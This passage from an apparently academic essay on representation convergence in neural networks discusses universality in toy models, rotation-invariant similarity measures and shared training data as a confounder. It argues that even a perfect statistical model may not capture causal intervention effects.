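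Some of the findings above fit this view. The BiT networks disagreed less than the smaller classifiers, larger Pythia models had more stable circuits, and Kazdan and colleagues found that capable models respond more to a text's meaning than to its wording. But evidence from small networks is mixed. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on group theory problems and found that they all used solutions from one family, but which of those solutions a given network learned was arbitrary.

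The measure of similarity also matters. Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network represents as similar, using distances between representations. Rotating a representation leaves those distances unchanged, so this measure would count the original and rotated latents of the disc pictures as identical, although interventions on them have different effects. Two networks could therefore converge completely by this measure and still represent different causes.

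Networks may also converge because they share training data. Large language models learn from much of the same web text, and image captions come from people who describe the world in similar ways. All the Pythia models were trained on one dataset. If the shared data contain a stable confounder, better networks will reproduce its effects more accurately and therefore agree more closely with each other. Even a perfect statistical model of reality is a model of the distribution of observations, which generally does not determine the effects of interventions.

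Researchers could test this explanation by training networks on data sources with different confounding. Good networks of any design would converge to 1.333 in the school's town and to 1.167 in the town with more variable vouchers. Only a comparison between the towns would show that neither group of networks had learned the effect of tutoring.
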